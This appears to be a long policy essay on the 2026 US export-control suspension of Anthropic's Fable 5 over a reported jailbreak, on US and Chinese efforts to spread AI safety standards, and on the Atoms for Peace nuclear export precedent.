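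Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four:

1. Government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
2. The company quickly tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
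3. It provides staff and compute for joint research.
4. It works toward a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, something officials did not have in June. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find.

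### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that certain exports now need a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period of an ordinary rule, and can stay confidential. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

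The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for an order that also applied to civilians in Canada.

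Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. US rules count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets only text back, and the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling.

| What counts as the export | Whose access it would restrict | Main difficulty |
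|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with cyberattacks | The letter covered every answer |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS has long said that remote use of software is not an export |

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build one might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will use a second argument, that access amounts to a release because competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation.

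The essay finds both arguments weak. BIS has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. The argument about dangerous answers is weak because Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help to build.

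BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services also support the critics. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it. The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on model weights did not help Commerce's case, because it did not cover hosted access. That case therefore looks weak for ordinary users and much stronger for foreign employees who can handle the weights.

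### The lawsuit and later use of the power

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It builds its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "existential".

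Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by every law Commerce could rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the Supreme Court relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and by early December no ruling or dismissal had become public. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and Legion can reply that Commerce could reimpose the controls at any time with another letter.

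No second order of this kind has become public, though one could have been issued in a confidential letter. Anthropic released new versions of both models in September and November. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) said in October that US controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since mid-June, but the report it cites for this is about the Anthropic order. When BIS restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in November, it tied the license requirement to the chips, so it didn't need to claim that remote access is an export.

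The government may not need to use the power often. On June 26 another AI developer said it had shown its next models to officials before launch and, at their request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown describes no order in that case, but the developer had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for two weeks. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little warning.

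### Was the order justified?

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein relates it, a company that both sides trusted showed officials that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help equivalent to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused.

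Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor, already known flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It later found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. According to Kahn's follow-up report in Fortune (2026), about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter that made a similar point and asked the government to lift the controls. They thought the order hurt defenders, who use such models to find flaws before attackers do.

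The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the problem was minor. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and CAISI reportedly praised the old safeguards as well as the new ones. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and officials may have seen more than they disclosed.

Some observers thought the order was political. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Kahn also cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said Anthropic had angered the White House by asking an expert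 whom officials saw as a partisan Democrat to review Amazon's findings.

Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or taking national security to an extreme. He found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Other critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If officials had only wanted to punish the company, they would probably have kept the controls for longer than 18 days.

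Critics can argue that the order was disproportionate without questioning anyone's motives. Rasser proposes a government agency that would match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and closer monitoring. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could temporarily restrict access. It would check urgent claims within 72 hours and be required to publish its findings. The government had no such procedure in June, when it acted on a private report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

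### What the order did for safety

The order supports two premises of the conditions argument, that export terms can address safety and that the exporter can enforce them. Commerce got a new safeguard for every Fable 5 user in under three weeks. It had not sought such a safeguard in any of its published terms for chip sales or export packages. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could withdraw the model within hours and add the classifier for all users at once. Moonshot could not have done either for copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

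The safety gain was probably small. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker blocked by the new classifier can get the same help from Kimi. The commitments to test future models before release may matter more, because the next problem could involve abilities that no open model has. But the commitments are voluntary, and they let American officials, but not foreign ones, examine the models.

Export law is also a poor tool for fixing safeguards, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The order protected the public from American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm alert, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on AI users' nationality. If developers adopt such checks, a future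 order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep using the unrepaired model. Washington would face much less pressure at home to restore access quickly.

### Foreign reactions and evidence of switching

The day after the shutdown, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the European response a "wake-up call". Leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to leading American models. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration, and his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he did not get even an informal guarantee. By October the EU and Canada were planning a partnership to strengthen their bargaining position and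 explore alternatives to the American stack.

Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, and thinks a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better methods than shutting down its own most profitable companies. He may be right, but a hospital in Lyon loses its model whatever the government's motive. Lutnick's explanation won't have reassured foreign buyers much. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A foreign government can prepare for a published safety test much more easily than for a judgment about another country's interests.

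There is little evidence that customers switched. Rasser warns that each unpredictable interruption could push developers and governments toward Chinese models, but he doesn't name any that switched. Chinese models became much more popular on OpenRouter in the year to September 2026, but that year began nine months before the order, and low prices explain much of their appeal. Greenberg Traurig advised international customers to prepare for controls on other models and to plan how they would reroute their work. A company that follows this advice may keep using Claude and have an open-weight model as a backup.

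A rough calculation suggests why many customers would stay. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a buyer and a Chinese open-weight model is worth 90. If the buyer loses the American model for 18 days every year, the cost is:

100 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

The American model is then worth 95 and remains the better choice. The actual loss in June was smaller for customers who could make do with Opus 4.8, and larger for a company like Legion, whose developers couldn't do their jobs. A defense ministry would worry less about losing access for 18 days than about losing it in a crisis, when it would need the model most. It might choose the open-weight model even if it expected such a cutoff only once in 20 years. It would then be using a model whose safeguards nobody can repair remotely.

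Reiners wants Washington to guarantee its allies access to American AI. An unconditional guarantee would remove the threat of suspension that led to Fable 5's new classifier. Washington could instead promise that whenever it suspends a developer's newest model, allies will keep access to the previous one, as customers kept access to Opus 4.8 in June.

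## American and Chinese offers of AI safety standards and training

In June the US government imposed a safeguard on a model that an American company hosts. Countries that adopt foreign AI can also take up the exporter's safety practices voluntarily. The America First Policy Institute assumes this when it argues that US standards will spread with US technology, and *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie essay by Arindrajit Basu (2026), describes a similar ambition in Beijing. If standards do spread this way, a sale could make the buyer's country safer even without a safety condition in the contract.

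The diffusion of safety norms through adoption means that a country takes up an exporter's way of judging and limiting AI risks because it uses that exporter's technology. There are four main channels:

- **Technical standards** are shared written specifications. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that they can turn a general law into clear instructions and give testers a common baseline.
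- **Testing methods** include the questions, tools and pass marks that a government uses to check a model.
- **Training** gives officials and engineers habits and contacts that they take back to their own ministries and companies.
- **Product defaults** are the settings a product arrives with, such as a filter that is already on.

Defaults can reach users fastest because they require no decision by the buyer's government. They can also spread norms that have little to do with safety. For example, Basu expects that Chinese language models might censor talk of a right to protest wherever people use them.

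### How to tell whether a norm came with a product

A country that buys American chips and later requires safety tests may have copied the European Union or reacted to a scandal at home. To tell whether the purchase had an effect, researchers would need to compare the country with similar ones that didn't buy the chips. Suppose that ten countries buy an American stack and ten similar ones don't, and that two in each group already require tests. Five years later, six of the buyers and five of the others require them. Four buyers have added the requirement, but so have three of the others, so the purchase accounts for only about one of the four new cases among buyers.

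Copied details are better evidence of a supplier's influence than shared principles, because nearly every government says it wants trustworthy AI. China, for example, has detailed technical standards for labeling AI-generated content. If countries that bought Chinese models adopted the same labels, and neighbors with American models didn't, buying the models would be a likely cause. That explanation would be more likely if the buyers had shown no interest in labels beforehand, since a government may choose a supplier whose rules it already likes.

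India, Indonesia and other countries now block content or shut down the internet. Basu attributes the spread of these controls mainly to politics inside those countries and doubts that they simply copied China. Observers can easily mistake the cause because China sold network equipment around the world.

Safety norms can also spread without AI sales. Chinese experts now write about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control in much the same terms as Western safety institutes, although Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China. There is little evidence yet that any country adopted tests of dangerous AI abilities because of the stack it bought.

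### China's plans and its new organization

China began by offering training. At the United Nations in September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang (2024) announced an AI capacity-building plan in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. He promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries, and said nearly 40 countries had taken part in the first workshop. He also offered to share China's practices in testing, certifying and regulating AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*, Zeng (2024), who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, calls safety and governance vital parts of the plan, alongside infrastructure, data and public education.

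The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025), which China's foreign ministry published in July, backs the main international standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It calls for a system of risk testing, shared information about threats, and regular safety checks on AI in public services. It doesn't specify funding amounts or set conditions for countries that want help. ANSI (2025), the private body that coordinates American standards, highlights the plan's proposals for common standards on computing power and on energy and water use. Those standards would make equipment easier to connect and cheaper to run, but governments couldn't use them to determine whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

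China's plan proposes platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country would not need another test elsewhere. This would help a country with no testers of its own, but it would also make that country's safety depend on the foreign tester. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judged that China's evaluation system for frontier risks was behind the American one.

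In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said in July that over five years China would provide 5,000 places in training programs and seminars for developing countries, build AI application centers with six regional groups, and give 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. He spoke of keeping AI under human control and of measures "to forestall loss of control", but didn't say how many of the 5,000 places would be for safety training.

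A day earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). More signed over the summer, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6. China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as still preparing for full operations.

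The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains its terms article by article. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. A council of all members, with at least two-thirds present, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted.

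WAICO's functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. It will also match members that need AI with members that supply it, so one organization would deal with both sales and safety rules. Companies may contribute money if the council approves and the money doesn't distort the organization's aims. A supplier such as Huawei could therefore help fund the organization that coordinates its customers' rules. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules, but it has none now.

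### China's safety framework

China's most detailed work on dangerous AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, first published it in 2024 and has revised it each September since. The 2025 version, which Sheehan and Singer studied, warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in circuit breakers for extreme situations. It offered little advice on open models beyond saying that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

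In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says it sees signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement and warns that the technology could advance beyond human foresight and control. The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The committee still calls promoting innovation the most important task.

Companies don't have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer point out that China can turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. They also note that censorship, more than catastrophic risk, has driven the binding rules China has made so far.

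A binding Chinese standard could do more for safety in other countries than all 5,000 training places. If Beijing required developers to remove weapons data before training their models, as Moonshot did with hacking material, everyone who downloaded a Chinese model would get the safer version, whether or not their government knew about the rule.

### The American offer

The United States offers stronger testing than China but less training. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. A ministry in Jakarta, for example, can read CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 before deciding whether to use the model. These evaluations are probably the most useful safety help either government gives other countries, because they cover specific products and dangerous capabilities.

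CAISI also has a commercial task. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If a country planned to require tests of American models, CAISI might advise it on how to run the tests while objecting to the requirement.

The United States helped found the group of government institutes that ran the joint tests in nine languages. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members develop testing methods together, which gives smaller institutes practice in testing as well as results. Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members, which did not include China. In February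 2025, China set up a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

American training programs mostly teach people to use AI. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, US officials announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer agency. Its volunteers will help partner countries use American AI in fields such as health and farming. A volunteer who sets up a clinic's software may teach the staff to protect patients' data but is unlikely to teach a regulator how to test a model for biological risks. In the same month, CAISI began a project on standards for AI agents.

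The United States has pulled back in other areas. Basu reports that it cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy and, at the start of 2026, left two international groups that worked on digital rights and cybersecurity training. Basu also finds that the diplomatic part of the AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence and sets out no other agenda. This criticism seems right about training and institutions but undervalues the tests.

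| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | Voluntary framework on weapons, loss of control and agents | Published tests of models' dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| Money | No sums in the 2024 and 2025 plans | Export finance, with no share reserved for safety |
| People | 5,000 training places over five years | Tech Corps volunteers, mainly for putting AI to use |
| Conditions on recipients | None in the two plans; WAICO members will pay dues | None for using CAISI's reports; chip sales can carry security terms |

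China reports the number of training places and workshops it offers, which is a poor measure of the skills people gain. If 100 countries shared the 5,000 places equally, each would get ten a year for five years. If one place in ten were for safety testing, each country would send one person a year, perhaps to a short seminar. That could help an existing safety-testing team but wouldn't be enough to create one.

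### What adopting countries ask for

Recipient countries seldom ask for help with safety first. UNCTAD (2025), the United Nations body for trade and development, asks for help with infrastructure, data and skills. It also says that most developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but little influence over it. At the Shanghai conference in July, the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand called for all countries to share and govern AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry also reports that they praised China's role, which is usual in a host's summary of its guests' speeches.

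Many governments take what is useful from each side. Kenya joined the Western-led testing network and then signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil and Indonesia signed it too, although their large data centers need American chips. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei for a government project while telling private data centers to obey US chip rules.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, but some have since signed on to WAICO. Signing shows little about a country's safety norms, because WAICO has no entry requirements and no safety rules for members to accept. A government can join for the training or the weather system and keep its own laws.

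Some countries are also writing rules together. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a planned digital trade pact among the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, that would require shared sites for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. If every member required the same test, American and Chinese suppliers would have to pass it to sell in a market of more than 600 million people. Any one member would find it harder to impose a test alone, because suppliers could skip a small market.

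### Does the rivalry produce more help or conflicting standards?

Competition for influence has probably increased the amount of training on offer. China went from offering ten workshops to offering 5,000 training places in less than two years. In the United States, *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) urged the government to put American AI at the center of its work with developing countries, and the Tech Corps followed seven months later. But most of this training teaches people to use a supplier's products, because that wins customers. The United States also left the two cyber groups despite the rivalry, and Basu thinks the American retreat gave China an opportunity.

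In 2024 the American and Chinese governments, though competing, still supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. China's resolution, on capacity building, had 143 sponsors.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, fear a split now between American and Chinese standards. They argue that as Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export models, while American companies will face higher costs and more political dilemmas. These concerns are mainly commercial, and the effect on safety depends on what adopting countries do with two sets of tests.

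Suppose that an American test and a Chinese test would each let a dangerous model pass 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If a country requires a model to pass both, the chance that the dangerous one gets through is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If the country accepts a pass from either, the chance is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

Having two tests is therefore much safer than having one if a country requires developers to pass both, but much less safe if developers can choose which to take. Real tests would miss some of the same problems, so both effects would be smaller. Requiring both tests costs more, which a large American or Chinese developer could easily afford but a start-up in Nairobi might not. Mutual recognition would save that money, but if it covered weak tests, the result would be close to the 51%.

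American and Chinese standards are still fairly close on the gravest risks, though they differ much more over political speech. American testers and TC260 both worry about weapons, hacking and AI that escapes control, and both governments work through ISO. A country could combine CAISI's hacking tests with the Chinese advice to exclude weapons data without conflict. Standards for AI agents could be harder to combine, because both governments are writing guidance at the same time, and a company that has built its agents around one set of rules will be reluctant to rebuild them for another.

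### The talks between Trump and Xi

Washington and Beijing could prevent some of this by agreeing on shared tests, but their talks in the autumn of 2026 produced no such agreement. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other and officials needed to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

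Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In its account, China endorsed keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

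None of these announcements included a common safety test or minimum terms for exports. The two governments could start with something narrower than a treaty, such as a shared set of questions for checking whether a model helps with biological weapons. Both say they fear that danger, and neither would lose sales if the other's models refused to answer such questions.

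## Nuclear exports under Atoms for Peace as a precedent

Before AI, the United States exported another dangerous technology under conditions. From the 1950s it offered other countries nuclear reactors, fuel and training in return for promises to use them peacefully. In a 1957 paper, the National Security Council predicted that American leadership in this trade would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards", meaning inspections and the records of nuclear material that inspectors check (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Supporters of AI exports make much the same argument today.

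### Early exports and India's 1974 test

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations, President Eisenhower (1953) proposed an international atomic energy agency that would receive uranium from the nuclear powers and share it with other countries for farming, medicine and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but most buyers still got their reactors and fuel directly from a supplier country, and the agency's inspections became more important than its role in supplying fuel.

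Uranium can fuel a power plant or a bomb, depending on how far a country enriches it. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that most reactors and all uranium bombs need. Enrichment removes the other atoms. If the plant loses none of the 7, the number of atoms left at each stage is:

- Reactor fuel (5% uranium-235): 7 ÷ 0.05 = 140
- The upper limit for low-enriched uranium (20%): 7 ÷ 0.20 = 35
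- Weapons material (90%): 7 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 8

A plant that has enriched uranium to 20% has already removed 965 of the roughly 992 atoms it must remove from every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to make weapons material. A country can also get bomb material by reprocessing, which means chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

Many early exports were research reactors, which are used to train scientists and make medical isotopes but generate no electricity. The United States at first supplied them with fuel enriched to below 20%, then began to export highly enriched fuel because it improved their performance. The reactor it supplied to Iran, which started up in 1967, ran on fuel enriched to about 93%. Since 1978 the US government has helped operators switch to low-enriched fuel, and it has taken back much of the highly enriched fuel.

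India's case showed the weakness of a promise without inspections. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, called the test a peaceful explosion and denied breaking its promise. The suppliers had not defined "peaceful", and they could not get the plutonium back. A ban on "misuse" in a data center contract could fail in the same way.

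### Rival suppliers in the 1970s

In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil was buying its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, but it had two reasons to look elsewhere. The US government would not sell it the technology to make fuel, which West Germany offered. The United States had also become an unreliable supplier of enriched uranium, having stopped taking firm orders in 1974 because its plants were fully booked.

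Washington pressed West Germany to cancel the deal. The Germans refused but accepted stricter inspections. Over the next four decades, Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors, and the German enrichment method proved too expensive. Brazil's navy developed its own centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries use for enrichment, in a secret program that the inspections did not cover.

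France signed contracts to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea gave up its plant in 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor. France stopped work on Pakistan's in 1978. According to Miller, the United States partly or wholly succeeded in blocking proposed exports or tightening inspections in five cases in the 1970s: Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of the buyers and sellers were American allies or partners, so Washington could threaten to withhold more than nuclear fuel.

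Pakistan still acquired nuclear weapons, using centrifuge designs stolen from the European enrichment company Urenco. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Urenco contractor, took the designs home in the mid-1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs are the closest nuclear equivalent to stolen model weights, because Khan could copy them while Urenco kept the originals.

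The main supplier countries responded to this competition by agreeing on common rules. NTI, a US organization that works on nuclear security, traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group to India's test. The group began meeting in 1975, and its first members included the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and France. Its guidelines, published in 1978, called for inspections of exported items, physical protection, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France and West Germany had already said they would stop selling reprocessing plants.

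The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules removed some, but not all, of the advantage a supplier could gain by requiring weaker safeguards. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied. The group did not adopt that condition until 1992. During those 14 years, a supplier that required these inspections could lose a sale to one that did not. Argentina bought a West German reactor in 1979 although Canada's offer was cheaper, partly because Canada insisted on inspections of every Argentine nuclear site.

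The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not binding. In 2008 it exempted India at the United States' request, although India did not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. China joined in 2004 and later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which also does not allow full inspections. According to later research cited by Miller, competition among suppliers can cause a "race to the bottom" in export standards.

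The Cold War rivals could still agree on rules because neither wanted its customers to get nuclear weapons. Miller notes that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and inspections to control its clients' programs. A nuclear-armed ally would have been harder for Moscow to control and could have drawn it into a war. The United States and China similarly share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists, but they have much less reason to agree on which countries may have powerful AI.

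### Section 123 agreements

American companies cannot export reactors or their fuel to a country until its government has signed an agreement under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists nine terms that the buyer must normally accept, which cover three of the four kinds of export condition.

| Kind of condition | Terms in a Section 123 agreement | Nearest term for AI exports |
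|---|---|---|
| Anti-diversion | Permanent inspections of what the United States supplies; US consent before the buyer passes it on | Permission to resell chips, and checks on their location |
| Security | Adequate physical protection | The AI Diffusion Rule's guards, staff vetting and audits |
| Usage | No weapons or other military use; US consent to enrichment and reprocessing | Limits on Chinese customers, and the Diffusion Rule's permission for large training runs |
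| Safety | None of the nine terms deals with reactor accidents | None in the published terms for chip sales |

The United States can also demand that a country without nuclear weapons return what it received if it tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement. This right extends to nuclear material made with the exported equipment. A similar clause for chips could cover models trained on them, but a government that handed over the weights could secretly keep a copy.

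A president who wants to drop one of the terms needs a vote of approval from Congress. Agreements that keep all the terms take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress votes to block them, and the president can veto that decision. The process gives Congress little power to block an agreement, but it requires the government to send Congress the agreement and an assessment of the risk that it will help spread nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department did not have to do this for its chip deals with the Gulf.

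Inspections have also become more demanding. Iraq and North Korea had hidden parts of their weapons programs from the IAEA, so in 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. This lets them look for a secret centrifuge plant as well as check the uranium a country has reported.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

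The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms in 2009, when it renounced enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Additional Protocol. Officials call this combination the gold standard. South Korean companies built the country's Barakah nuclear plant, but their design included American technology, so the Emirates also needed US agreement. The foreign direct product rule gives the US government similar power over AI chips made in Taiwan.

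Only two of the 26 Section 123 agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, according to Menton (2026) in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. The Emirates' agreement lets them renegotiate if another country in the region receives better terms. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, found that American efforts against the spread of fuel-making technology had hardly been "steadfast".

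Saudi Arabia resisted those terms for more than a decade and signed an agreement without them in July 2026. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If they then agree in writing, a Saudi plant could enrich uranium to 5%, or up to 20% after a further study. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

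The agreement also replaces the Additional Protocol with a special inspection arrangement. IAEA inspectors may visit sites involved in the American partnership at 24 hours' notice. But the Arms Control Association interprets the agreement as not letting them demand access to undeclared sites elsewhere, so the arrangement is better for detecting diversion of American material than for detecting a secret Saudi program. According to Menton, only two other US nuclear partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack the protocol, and both belong to a regional inspection system.

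Supporters of the deal point to competition. Before it was signed, Saudi Arabia had sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two power reactors. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that the gold standard was unrealistic because state-owned rivals would sell reactors without requiring it. Carnegie instead recommended an ordinary Section 123 agreement, which would still have let Washington veto most enrichment and reprocessing.

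Competition is a much weaker explanation for the enrichment terms. FDD (2026), a US think tank, found no public evidence that China or Russia had offered the Saudis enrichment. Russia prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, so it would lose business if customers made their own. Rival offers could explain why Washington stopped insisting that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment, but not why it offered the Saudis a path toward enrichment.

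The United States seems to have made its concessions in exchange for business. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with a list of approved suppliers that should favor American companies, and the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". But the sales may not follow, since American officials made similar predictions about the US agreement with India, and no US company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

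AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026 (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). President Trump has said it also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognized Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support an American plant.

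The Emirates can now ask for similar terms. A concession to one buyer may therefore weaken the conditions on its neighbor, in both the nuclear trade and the AI chip trade.

### Did nuclear exports spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even research reactors and training for scientists increased the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

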